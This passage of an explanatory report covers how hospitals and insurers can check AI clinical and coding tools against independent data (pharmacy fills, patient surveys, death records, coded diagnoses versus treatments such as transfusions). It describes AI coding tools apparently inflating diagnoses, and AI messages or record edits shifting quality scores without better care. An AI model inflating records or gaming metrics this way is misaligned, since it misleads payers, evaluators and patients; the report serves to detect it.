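Insurance claims may miss prescriptions that patients buy with cash or a discount card. Researchers worried about this after American pharmacies began selling some common drugs for $5 or less a month in 2006, but a 2012 study of those programs found that claims data did include such purchases. Pharmacy networks are less likely to miss them because they can record a fill however the patient pays. Neither source captures free samples from a doctor's office.

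The gap between reported drug use and claims records can be large. *Pharmaceutical Cost-Saving Strategies and their Association with Medication Adherence* surveyed older Americans with supplementary Medicare insurance. While 92% said they took prescription drugs, only 73% had a claim in the Medicare drug database. Some may have overstated their use, and others may have gotten their drugs through coverage or sources that the database didn't track.

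An AI tool may also change how many fills are missing from the claims. If it starts showing patients cheaper cash prices, some fills could disappear from the claims, and adherence would seem to fall even though patients were taking as many pills as before.

Late claims cause a similar error. If a hospital compares last year's complete claims with this year's claims up to yesterday, the missing recent claims will make it look as though patients have stopped collecting their drugs. The evaluator should allow the same waiting period for both years, say six months after the last fill date. The evaluator should also save a copy of the data at that point, because insurers can later correct or delete claims.

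Automatic refills can make patients appear adherent when they aren't. Dutch clinicians interviewed for *Feasibility study of a digitalized nurse practitioner-led intervention to improve medication adherence* described "false adherent" patients who collected repeat supplies but never took them. An AI tool that requests refills could produce such fills, so pharmacy data are only partly independent of it. A tool that only drafts notes can't produce them.

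Blood tests come closer than pharmacy records to showing what patients take. *Medication adherence, medical record accuracy, and medication exposure in real-world patients* tested 821 American adults for a range of common drugs. Of the medicines it assessed, 46% were in both the medical record and the patient's blood, 30% were only in the record and 23% were only in the blood. The study didn't include pharmacy fills, so it doesn't show how many of the undetected drugs patients had collected. A hospital could test a random sample of patients before and after it adopts a tool to see whether a rise in fills means more people are taking their medicine.

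### Better prescribing or better documentation

A tool can raise an insurer's score on Medicare's statin measure with or without treating more patients. The score is the percentage of members with a recorded diagnosis of heart or artery disease who collect at least one moderate- or high-strength statin during the year. The measure excludes members with certain conditions, including muscle pain, a known side effect of statins.

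Suppose an insurer has 1,000 eligible members and 850 collect a statin. Its score is 85%, which earns three stars out of five in the 2026 ratings. If an AI tool prompts doctors to prescribe statins to patients they had overlooked, and 50 more members collect one, the score rises to 900/1,000, or 90%. If the tool instead documents muscle pain for 50 members who don't take a statin, those members are excluded from the calculation and the score rises to 850/950, or 89.5%. Both scores earn four stars, although more members are treated only in the first case.

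The evaluator can tell these cases apart by fixing the group of patients before the tool is deployed and counting how many collect a statin. The count rises from 850 to 900 in the first case and stays at 850 in the second. Fixing the group also keeps newly recorded diagnoses from changing the denominator.

*Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* describes what may be a real effect of software on treatment. After a health system introduced alerts about patients who had recently had a heart attack, doctors prescribed more statins and more patients reached their cholesterol targets. The study was observational, and cholesterol testing also increased, so some of the improvement may have come from testing different patients. Fill records would help show whether more patients had obtained the drugs, though some of the extra patients may not have needed them.

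### Getting the data without the vendor

A hospital may already have fill records in its EHR, and its own analysts can extract them without involving the AI tool's vendor. But the EHR may retrieve them selectively. UCSF's EHR retrieves up to a year of a patient's fills only when an event such as an appointment, refill request or message triggers a search, and Duke's updates them only when someone schedules a visit. If the tool prompts more follow-up visits, the EHR will retrieve more fills, and patients will appear to collect more of their drugs. The hospital can avoid this by requesting fills for every patient on the same schedule, if its data agreement allows.

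The evaluator can also ask insurers or CMS for claims. The hospital sends them a list of patients and the dates on which the tool was in use, and the insurers or CMS return the prescription fills, identified by study number. The vendor doesn't handle either file. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, researchers linked the EHRs of two Massachusetts health networks to Medicare claims by policy number, birth date and gender, with a 98.7% success rate. This method covers only patients whose insurers take part.

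Linking a fill to a particular prescription is harder than linking it to a patient. UCSF's order numbers didn't appear in the pharmacy data, so Michaels and Pourian matched records by patient, pharmacy, drug and date. They often needed the phone number to match a pharmacy, because a pharmacy's identifier could change when its owner did. They also had to remove duplicates, since two visits in a week could bring in the same fill twice. Duke's EHR and Surescripts used different drug codes, and one EHR code could correspond to several of the pharmacy's package codes.

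A missed match makes a filled prescription look uncollected, while a duplicate adds a fill that never happened. An AI tool can change how often these errors occur. Suppose patients fill 80% of their prescriptions both before and after a tool is introduced, and the linking software initially finds 90% of those fills, so the recorded rate is 72%. Because the tool drafts orders with more standard drug names, the software then finds 95% of the fills, and the recorded rate rises to 76% even though patients still fill 80% of their prescriptions.

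To avoid this error, the evaluator can link fills by patient and active ingredient, without using the prescription order. This is enough to calculate the proportion of days covered, but counting uncollected prescriptions also requires the orders. For that count, someone who doesn't know which orders the tool drafted should check a random sample of unmatched orders from both periods.

The data should also cover more than one pharmacy. *Integrating Pharmacy and Registry Data Strengthens Clinical Assessments of Patient Adherence* warns that a patient who starts using a single pharmacy can look more adherent in that pharmacy's data. If a tool sends most prescriptions to the hospital's own pharmacy, that pharmacy's records would show more fills even if patients had only switched pharmacies.

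## Patient surveys and death records

Pharmacy records can't show whether nurses listened to a patient or explained her medicines. Hospitals have to ask her, and those in the US use a standard survey called HCAHPS. Medicare penalizes most general hospitals that don't take part. The scores published in April 2026 drew on about 2.32 million completed surveys from 4,349 hospitals, according to CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026).

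### How the hospital survey works

Suppose a woman goes home after two nights in the hospital with pneumonia. The hospital includes her on a list of discharged patients that it sends to a CMS-approved survey vendor it has hired. The vendor removes ineligible patients to form the sample frame, then draws a random sample from it. If she is selected, the vendor contacts her by email, mail or phone between 48 hours and 42 days after she leaves. If she doesn't answer, it tries again, stopping 49 days after the first attempt. CMS receives her answers without her name and calculates the hospital's scores. The main score for a question is usually the share of patients who chose the best answer, such as "Always".

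Eighteen outside vendors handle 99.98% of the surveys, and a few hospitals run the survey themselves. Hospitals can use the results to improve care, but an AI tool that writes to the health record normally has no way to change the answers, because the vendors collect them.

Hospitals may tell patients to expect a survey and encourage them to complete it. They must not offer rewards, show patients the questions in advance or hint at the answers the hospital wants. CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024) bans staff from wearing buttons that say "Always" or "10". A poster may say "Tell us about your stay" but not "Our doctors and nurses always listen carefully to you", because that echoes the survey. These examples come from the May 2024 draft, but CMS's *HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0 Summary of Changes* (2024) lists no change to them among the final version's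 major revisions. The final version is still current, with an April 2026 addendum, according to CMS's *Quality Assurance* (2026).

CMS then adjusts the scores, because some patients give higher ratings than others for the same care, and people answer differently by phone than on paper. The adjustment accounts for each patient's age, education, language, general health, type of care (medical, surgical or maternity), and speed of reply compared with the hospital's other patients that month. General health is the patient's own rating rather than a count of recorded diagnoses, so an AI scribe that makes patients look sicker in their records can't improve the survey score the way it can improve a death ratio.

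### Who gets a survey

The hospital's records still determine who is eligible for the survey. Patients must be adults who stayed overnight, were alive at discharge and did not have a psychiatric or substance abuse problem as their main diagnosis. The vendor also excludes prisoners, patients with a foreign home address, and patients discharged to a nursing home or hospice care. Most of this information comes from the diagnosis and discharge fields, which a documentation or coding tool may fill in.

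Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients eligible for its survey, and 700 would give it the top rating. If everyone replies, its score is 70%. A new AI tool reads the discharge notes and wrongly records that 100 patients who went home with a visiting nurse went to a nursing home, which removes them from the survey. These patients had long, difficult stays, and only 40 of them would have given the top rating. Of the 900 patients left, 660 would give the top rating, so the score rises to 73.3% even though no patient had a better stay.

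Filling in blank fields can only shrink the sampling frame, because CMS requires vendors to include a patient unless they have positive evidence that she is ineligible. For example, a patient whose discharge field was blank may be excluded once the field is filled in. If the new entries are correct, the frame becomes more accurate, but scores from before and after the tool was introduced aren't comparable.

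A diagnosis can also exclude a patient from the survey after the vendor has contacted her. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) requires the vendor to reclassify a surveyed patient as ineligible if it later learns that she was ineligible. If a coder changes a patient's main diagnosis from pneumonia to alcohol withdrawal three weeks after discharge, her answers presumably no longer count.

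An outsider can detect many of these changes from the counts. A hospital that leaves patients off the list it sends must tell the vendor how many it excluded and why, and vendors must keep the sample frame for at least three years. In its training, CMS uses an invented example of an updated file with 27 patients instead of 30 and instructs trainees to investigate. In the earlier example, the number of nursing home exclusions would rise by 100, and the evaluator could check whether nursing homes had billed for those patients. The hospital could also survey the excluded patients separately, because anyone may use the public-domain questions unofficially.

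### Who replies

Only about 26% of eligible patients complete the survey, so a small change in who replies can matter more than a mistake in the frame. Let s be the share of sampled patients who would give the top rating, r₁ their response rate, and r₀ the response rate of everyone else. Then

score = s·r₁ / (s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀).

The score equals s only when satisfied and dissatisfied patients respond at the same rate. Suppose the vendor samples 1,000 patients, 700 of them satisfied, and 26% of each group reply. It receives 182 satisfied replies and 78 others, for a score of 70%. The next year, just as many patients are satisfied, but 14 more of the satisfied patients reply and 14 fewer of the dissatisfied ones do. The score rises to 196 of 260, or 75.4%. Vendors have to monitor the overall response rate every month, but that wouldn't reveal the change, because the rate stays at 26%. The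 adjustment for age, education and health won't help either, unless the patients who stopped replying differ from the others in those ways.

An AI tool could cause such a shift without anyone intending it. For example, a hospital might introduce a chatbot that asks patients how they are doing after they go home. Unhappy patients may complain to the chatbot and then ignore the survey. CMS allows follow-up calls that are a normal part of care but strongly recommends that its survey be the first formal one patients receive.

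An AI tool could also affect survey results through the contact details it collects. About 46% of hospitals now invite patients by email first, and CMS lets only the hospital supply or correct the email addresses. An AI check-in assistant that collects more addresses could bring in more replies from people who prefer to answer online. Patients without an email address stay in the sample and get a letter or call instead, so the assistant changes who is likely to reply but not who is eligible.

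### Real improvements and coached answers

An AI scribe may improve a patient's experience by letting her doctor look at her instead of a keyboard. A higher survey score for listening would then be a legitimate effect of the tool, because it resulted from a change in her care.

A message that reaches a patient after discharge can't have improved her stay, but it may change how she describes it in the survey. A language model asked to write a warm follow-up message could easily produce "we always listen carefully to you", which is close to the wording CMS bans. The ban covers anyone acting for the hospital, so the hospital should check the software's messages as well as its posters. Useful messages can also make survey answers less accurate. A patient who receives an AI-written list of warning symptoms two days after going home may report that she got this information before she left.

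The hospital could measure the effect of messages with no medical content by delaying them for a random half of patients until the survey has closed. If the other half give higher ratings, the messages are affecting the answers.

Evidence on whether scribes improve patients' experience is mixed. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covered 14 emergency departments in one American health system and linked a different patient survey to individual notes. Among patients whose notes were written with the AI scribe, 82.0% gave doctors the top rating for taking time to listen, compared with 76.6% of other patients. For likelihood to recommend, the shares giving the top rating were 77.6% and 75.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

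The hospital system collected the ratings without regard to which notes used AI, which is a strength. But clinicians chose when to turn the scribe on, and used it for only 8.6% of notes. They may have used it when they had time for a proper conversation, in which case patients would have felt listened to anyway. The researchers could adjust for how urgent the case was, but not for how rushed the doctor felt. Asking for consent might also have influenced patients, if doctors explained that the scribe would let them pay closer attention.

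In a smaller pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, patient satisfaction did not change. Ratings for listening rose among the heaviest users, but the increase was not statistically significant. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* found that most patients who replied thought the tool was helpful, but the researchers didn't know how many patients had received the survey, so nobody can tell how much non-response might have affected the result.

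HCAHPS is poorly suited to comparing doctors who use a scribe with doctors who don't. Its questions concern a hospital's doctors in general, and CMS warns that comparisons between wards or staff are unreliable without large samples. Even whole-hospital scores are imprecise. CMS asks for at least 300 completed surveys a year. If 75% of 300 patients choose the best answer to a question, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, and a change between two years is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about 7 points.

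### Patients who check their own notes

Patients can also help evaluate the notes directly. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems in 2017, before the current AI scribes existed. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one visit note in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) said they had found a mistake. About 42% of those patients considered the worst mistake serious.

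The researchers classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common concerned diagnoses (27.5%) and medical history (23.9%), followed by medications or allergies (14.0%). One note recorded a patient's DCIS, an early breast condition, as "disseminated cancer", and another doctor sent condolences. Other patients found records of physical exams that they said had never happened, or notes about someone else.

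Bell and colleagues did not check these reports against the records, so some may have been disagreements or misunderstandings. Only 21.7% of invited patients responded to the survey. The 21.1% is also a share of patients rather than of notes. Of patients who had read one note, 9.9% reported a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. If a hospital adopts a scribe and also encourages patients to read their notes, reported mistakes could rise even if the notes become more accurate.

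Patients with a master's degree or doctorate reported mistakes in their notes about twice as often as those with a high school education or less (25.6% versus 12.0%). The difference probably comes more from how many mistakes patients notice than from how many their notes contain.

No comparable survey of AI-drafted notes seems to exist. In the Davis pilot described earlier, Taylor and colleagues had doctors check the drafts from memory. Surveying patients would add a second account of the visit. Patients know which foot hurts, which pills they take, whether they have had an operation and whether the doctor listened to their lungs. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, 590 of the 1,655 comments that patients left on their records concerned errors, omissions or disagreements, and patients often explained how to correct the mistake.

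Patients are less able to judge a doctor's interpretation. The pneumonia patient can confirm that she was breathless, but not that "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" is the right term for it. She may also not notice that a test result is missing if nobody told her about it. Patient checks are therefore better at catching invented symptoms and exams than exaggerated severity.

A hospital could use patients to check an AI scribe by randomly choosing the visits at which doctors use it, then asking patients from visits with and without it about specific statements in their notes. Patients should see the signed note, because an AI-written summary may leave out the sentence that is wrong.

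### Death dates

A patient survey can't include the dead, so it misses the most serious outcome. Its scores can even fall when a tool saves very ill patients, because those patients may then become eligible for the survey and give lower ratings than people who had routine operations.

In the US, states register deaths, and the federal National Death Index combines their records. No AI scribe, triage tool or coding tool writes the date of death in these registries. But a doctor often certifies the cause of death, and software could help draft the wording, so an evaluator should count deaths from any cause.

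The evaluator should also count deaths over a fixed period, such as 30 days from arrival, wherever they occur. Suppose 50 patients a year die in a hospital. A tool then identifies dying patients earlier, and 15 of them go home with hospice care. Deaths in the hospital fall to 35, but 50 patients still die within 30 days. Going home may be what those 15 patients wanted, but the tool hasn't prevented any deaths.

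One-year survival for a patient admitted in December 2026 isn't known until December 2027, and the death registry then needs time to collect the records. Comparing too early distorts death rates as it does pharmacy claims, but here the error makes the tool look better. If the true death rate is 5% in both years, but the registry has received 98% of last year's deaths and 85% of this year's, the recorded rate falls from 4.9% to about 4.3%.

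Published hospital results also have long delays. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026), the surgical complication rates for October 2026 cover patients discharged between April 2023 and March 2025, so a tool installed in the summer of 2025 can't have affected them.

As with pharmacy fills, the evaluator also has to match patients to the records, usually by name, date of birth and other identifiers. A missed match makes a dead patient look alive, and a false match does the reverse. If d is the true death rate, m the share of deaths that the evaluator matches, and f the share of survivors matched by mistake, then

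recorded death rate = d·m + (1 − d)·f.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients die each year, and the evaluator matches 95% of the deaths and no survivors. If an AI registration tool then corrects misspelled names and the evaluator matches 99%, recorded deaths rise from 475 to 495. Using identifiers from an insurer's enrollment file for both years would prevent this false increase.

Deaths are also too rare for most single hospitals to detect a modest benefit. If 50 of 2,000 patients die one year and 40 of 2,000 the next, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 2.5% to 2.0%, a hospital would need about 13,800 patients before the tool and as many after it. At 2,000 patients a year, that would take about seven years before and seven years after, so several hospitals would have to pool their records.

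A simple death count can also mislead if a hospital begins to treat sicker patients. Dividing the count by expected deaths adjusts for this, but expected deaths depend on recorded diagnoses, and an AI tool can add diagnoses to the record. The ratio can therefore improve even if the number of deaths in the registry stays the same.

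## Checking coded data against independent signals

If a hospital's patients really are getting sicker, they should be receiving more intensive treatment, staying longer or dying more often, as well as having more diagnoses recorded. A discordance check therefore tests coded data by comparing a metric that the AI tool can influence with a signal it can't, to see whether they move together.

### Setting up the check

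Before looking at the results, the evaluator chooses the metric, the signal, the expected relation between them and the threshold for concern. Suppose the metric is the share of admissions coded with acute respiratory failure, and the signal is the share of patients who go on a ventilator. In past years, 30 of every 100 patients with the code needed a ventilator. If the code becomes more common because more patients have the condition, the share of patients on a ventilator should rise by about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of admissions with the code.

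The basic formula compares hospitals that adopted the tool with hospitals that didn't:

difference = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

As in the UCSF scribe study, the subtraction removes trends common to both groups. The evaluator calculates the difference once for the metric and once for the signal. If k is the expected rise in the signal for each one-point rise in the metric, then

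shortfall = k × (difference in metric) − (difference in signal).

Suppose the code rises from 4% to 7% of admissions at the adopters and from 4% to 5% elsewhere, so the rise is 2 points larger at the adopters. Ventilator use should then rise by 0.6 points more at the adopters. If it rises by only 0.1 points more, the shortfall is 0.5 points. An evaluator who had set the threshold at 0.3 points would then pull charts.

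Choosing the signal in advance matters because hospitals produce hundreds of possible signals, and someone who tries twenty and publishes only the one that stayed flat can make almost any hospital look suspicious.

### Anemia after childbirth

The best-known check of this kind comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the insurers' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They first looked at stays that hospitals can code at more than one level of severity. In the 10% of hospitals where complex coding grew most, the share of these stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, the share started higher and rose by 4.2 percentage points.

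The researchers then chose a diagnosis they could check against treatment, anemia from heavy blood loss in women who had given birth. The code can move a stay into a higher-paying tier. Doctors often treat the condition with a blood transfusion, which shows up reliably in claims. The researchers split hospitals by whether their use of this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Change |
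|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | +8.3 points |
| Anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | +0.3 points |
| Transfusion, high-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% | +0.4 points |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0 |

For every 1,000 maternity admissions, the high-growth hospitals added 80 more coded anemia diagnoses than the others did, but only 4 more transfusions.

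Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusion rates as flat, which is a little too strong, since the rate rose by half, from 0.8% to 1.2%. They also didn't state how large a rise they would have expected, but data from the other hospitals allow a rough estimate. In early 2025 those hospitals had 1.1 transfusions for every 8.2 anemia codes, or about 13%. At that rate, 8.0 extra points of anemia should bring about 1.1 extra points of transfusions. The actual difference was 0.4 points, a little over a third of that. This calculation assumes that every woman who had a transfusion also had the code. The published rates are also rounded, so the true difference in transfusions could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The two measures still disagree, but by less than "flat" suggests.

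### Does the disagreement mean inflated coding?

Hospitals and coding specialists objected that transfusion is the wrong standard. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out that doctors manage many cases of postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation. The coding rules don't require a transfusion either. Cheryl Ericson, a documentation specialist writing in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, explains that a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing.

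This is a good reply to an insurer that refuses to pay for one woman's anemia because she had no transfusion. It is a weaker reply to the trend, because doctors were presumably giving anemic women iron in 2022 as well. It explains the figures only if the high-growth hospitals used to code just the severe cases and now code the mild ones too.

The data partly support that claim. In 2022 the high-growth hospitals had one transfusion for every five anemia codes, while the others had one for every seven, so the high-growth group seems to have coded more sparingly. By 2025 it had one for every ten, while the others still had about one for every seven. About half of the high-growth hospitals' 8.3-point rise took them up to the other hospitals' rate, and the rest took them past it. Catching up could explain the first half, but it doesn't easily explain the second unless the other hospitals are still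 missing cases.

A more serious problem is that the researchers sorted hospitals by growth in the anemia code and then reported that the code had grown. Sorting this way can produce discordance by chance. If anemia coding and transfusions both varied randomly from year to year, with no trend in either, a group of hospitals chosen because their coding rose would show, on average, no rise in transfusions. Small hospitals are especially prone to this. The study included hospitals with as few as about 250 maternity admissions. If that figure covers all three years, such a hospital has about 21 admissions a quarter, with one or two anemia codes among them.

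Chance can't explain everything, though, because the pattern also appears across all the hospitals combined. The anemia code rose from 6.8% to 9.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. An evaluator could avoid the problem by sorting hospitals on something other than the result, such as the date each one switched on a coding tool.

The study lacks that date. Wennberg and colleagues did not observe which hospitals used AI, and they support the connection with surveys and a list of press releases. In one of those surveys, of 43 nonprofit health systems in late 2024, 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding. If the hospitals in the study were at all similar, many in the slow-growing group had the tools too. In *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reports that it reviewed hospitals that had publicly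 disclosed AI use, or whose vendors had, and often saw sharp increases. Its one example is a facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced the switch, compared with 0.9% at others in its state. A single facility is only anecdotal evidence, and the association doesn't list the adopters that saw no increase.

Coded severity was also climbing before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite the inspector general of the US health department, who found that Medicare stays shifted towards higher-severity billing from 2014 to 2019 and that many of the bills were vulnerable to inappropriate payment. Human coders produced that shift, and although AI may have sped up the trend, the March study can't separate AI's contribution from the earlier rise.

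### What the chart audit adds

One Blue Cross insurer reviewed charts as well as claims from a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, that system's use of the anemia code in maternity admissions rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. The insurer reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for postpartum anemia.

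If the audited charts were typical of the system's coded cases, little of the rise could be a correction. In 2024, 23.5% of admissions had the code, and at most a fifth of those, or 4.7% of admissions, also had the condition. At least 18.8% of admissions had the code without meeting the criteria. Even if every 2022 code was also wrong, unsupported codes rose by at least 15.9 percentage points, more than three-quarters of the total increase.

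For this one system, the audit resolves the two main objections. The reviewers judged the diagnosis against clinical criteria, not transfusions, so it doesn't matter that anemic women often need iron instead of blood. Earlier under-coding can't explain most of the rise either, because a missed case of anemia would meet the criteria once someone recorded it.

The audit doesn't resolve other objections. It can't show that AI was responsible, and it is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals because the insurer chose this one for being extreme. The insurer had money at stake and used its own doctor. The insurer doesn't report how many charts the doctor read, which criteria the doctor applied, or whether the doctor knew why it had picked those charts. The criteria matter a good deal. Ericson notes that physicians vary in when they feel comfortable making the diagnosis, and that one definition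 of excessive bleeding after a vaginal birth starts at 500 ml of blood and another at 1,000 ml.

Ericson thinks the insurers misread the coding rules, but she accepts that some facilities may over-report this diagnosis and that some consulting companies have stretched its definition. She wouldn't send a doctor a query about it based on routine daily blood counts.

A more convincing audit would mix charts from the outlier with charts from ordinary hospitals, remove the names, and have reviewers paid by neither side apply written criteria. If 20% of the outlier's cases passed and 80% of the other hospitals' did, few people would still blame the criteria for the outlier's low pass rate.

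### The $942 million estimate

In a larger analysis published in September 2026, the association estimated that more complex coding cost Blue Cross insurers $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. The insurers cover over 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per member a year.

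This time the example was patients who had major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% in this group, and recorded acid overload in the blood rose by 33%. The association said that treatment had not increased to match. For instance, anemia diagnoses had risen without more transfusions.

Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that the association also suggested why AI would have this effect. Many of these secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", the association wrote, which makes them well suited to detection by AI. Software can scan every result in a chart and propose a diagnosis for each one outside the normal range. A busy doctor may have seen the same result, judged that it would correct itself, and written nothing.

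If an AI tool proposes anemia whenever hemoglobin falls below 10, an auditor who compares the diagnoses it adds with the blood results will find perfect agreement, because the tool derived those diagnoses from the same results. The useful comparison is between years. If 15% of patients had a hemoglobin below 10 in both years, but anemia codes rose from 5% to 12%, the increase came from a change in coding rather than in patients' hemoglobin. This assumes that doctors tested the same kinds of patients in both years, which may not hold if the tool also prompts tests.

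The dollar figures are less certain than the anemia comparison. In the March study, the researchers estimated the cost by asking what insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. That method attributes every increase in complexity to coding, including any caused by sicker patients. They compared diagnoses with treatment only for anemia after childbirth, which they estimated had added $22 million. The association's March figure for all inpatient spending was $663 million, so most of it depends on the anemia finding also holding for diagnoses that nobody had compared with treatment.

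Blue Cross officials were more cautious in interviews than the headlines were. Luke Chalker, who oversees the association's data work, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI tools were playing a role. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, thought upcoding was more likely but said there "may be an element of correct coding" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

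### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association rejected the September analysis, saying that it "lacks the context needed" to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. A spokesperson told CNBC that patients are older and more complex, and that AI helps hospitals record their conditions appropriately. The spokesperson also complained that insurers use their own automated systems to cut and deny payments.

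The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month earlier, argues that the population is aging, chronic disease is spreading, and simpler procedures are moving out of hospitals, which leaves the sicker patients behind. These trends are real and could explain some of the national rise in complexity, but they don't fit the maternity figures well. Births haven't moved to outpatient clinics, and three years of aging can't have tripled the rate of anemia among mothers at one group of hospitals while the rate elsewhere stayed the same.

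The fact sheet's main number, a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, has a different weakness. The fact sheet calls the index a standard measure of how sick patients are, but a hospital's index is the average payment weight of its stays, and recorded diagnoses help set those weights. If AI tools add diagnoses, the index goes up, so the rise can't be used to tell whether patients became sicker or hospitals recorded more diagnoses. The association would have a much better argument if it could show that patients' first laboratory results or vital signs had worsened over the same years.

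Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, takes a middle position that seems about right. He told CNBC that many of the diagnoses are legitimate and nobody had recorded them before, but that some of the conditions "clinically just don't really matter".

### Sepsis codes and clinical criteria

Sepsis needs a different kind of check because no single treatment identifies it. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War* reports that Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told investors that in some places people arriving with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". She offered no data, but an evaluator can test the claim by counting sepsis cases twice, once from diagnosis codes and once from fixed clinical criteria. The criteria might be a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and a sign of organ damage, such as a sharp rise in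 creatinine. A computer can apply the same criteria to every patient in every year without relying on the notes.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions a year and installs a tool that suggests diagnoses.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Coded as sepsis and meets the criteria | 350 | 450 |
| Coded as sepsis but doesn't meet them | 50 | 150 |
| Meets the criteria but has no code | 150 | 50 |
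| All coded cases | 400 | 600 |
| All cases that meet the criteria | 500 | 500 |

The totals show that coded sepsis rose by half while clinical sepsis stayed level, so the increase came from changes in recording. The upper rows show that half of the 200 additional codes went to patients who met the criteria but whom doctors had previously missed, and half went to patients who didn't meet them. Hospitals could therefore correctly claim that more true cases were being coded, and insurers that more patients were being coded without meeting the criteria.

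Coding more patients as having sepsis matters for evaluation because hospitals also report how many sepsis patients die. Say 100 of the original 400 patients died, or 25%. If the 200 newly coded patients are milder cases and 20 of them die, as they would have anyway, the rate falls to 120 of 600, or 20%. The hospital appears to have become much better at treating sepsis, even though no more patients survived than before.

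The clinical criteria for sepsis are only partly independent because they require cultures and antibiotics, which a sepsis alert can prompt, as it could in the study of Epic's second model. If one product sends the alerts and also suggests the codes, coded sepsis and clinical sepsis may rise together, and comparing them would not reveal a problem. The evaluator can guard against this by also tracking deaths among all patients who arrived with a suspected infection, whether or not they later met the criteria.

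### Diagnoses with no matching service

Medicare Advantage pays insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. To check whether anyone treated these conditions, an evaluator can take each diagnosis that raised a payment and search the member's other claims from that year for a related test, drug, procedure or visit.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 members with a recorded diagnosis of diabetes, and 900 of them had a blood sugar test, a diabetes drug or another related service. A tool then adds the diagnosis for 200 more members, of whom only 60 had any such service. The share of members with a recorded diagnosis but no related service rises from 10% to 20%. Among the newly diagnosed members it is 70%, so the evaluator should look at them separately.

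The search has to leave out the visit at which someone recorded the diagnosis. Otherwise, everything an ambient scribe adds to an office note would pass automatically, because the office visit itself would count as the matching service.

A diagnosis with no matching service can also mean that the patient is getting poor care, which is worse than a false code. For example, a woman may have diabetes even though nobody has tested her blood or prescribed anything for a year. Other conditions, such as a leg amputated long ago, need little treatment. Somebody therefore still has to contact the patient or read the chart to find out which explanation is right.

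Insurers are an obvious place to apply this test, as hospitals often point out. The hospital association's fact sheet cites a 2025 MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. It also mentions an insurer that settled federal upcoding allegations in March 2026 and another that Massachusetts sued in May. Insurers that accept this check for hospitals' diagnoses should accept it for their own, though none of this makes their findings about hospitals wrong.

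### False alarms

A discordance check can flag a hospital that has done nothing wrong, because the independent signal may have changed for reasons unrelated to coding. For example, a maternity ward might start giving anemic women intravenous iron, so that fewer need transfusions, in the same year that it buys a coding tool. Anemia codes would rise while transfusions stayed flat, but the women would be getting better treatment than before. An evaluator with hospital records, and not only claims, could detect this by checking iron orders as well as transfusions.

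Transfusions, like deaths, are too rare for a single hospital's rate to be steady from year to year. A hospital with 2,000 births a year and a transfusion rate of 1% would average 20 transfusions a year, but could easily have 16 one year and 24 the next. That change, from 0.8% to 1.2%, is as large as the 0.4-point difference in the Blue Cross study.

Even a fairly accurate check produces many false alarms when most hospitals are honest. Suppose 20 of 200 hospitals are inflating a diagnosis, and the check flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 16 inflating hospitals and 9 honest ones, so more than a third of the alarms are false. If the evaluator repeats the check for 20 unrelated diagnoses, an honest hospital has a 64% chance of at least one alarm. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to withhold payment, though it is a good reason to read the hospital's charts.

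### When the tool learns to pass

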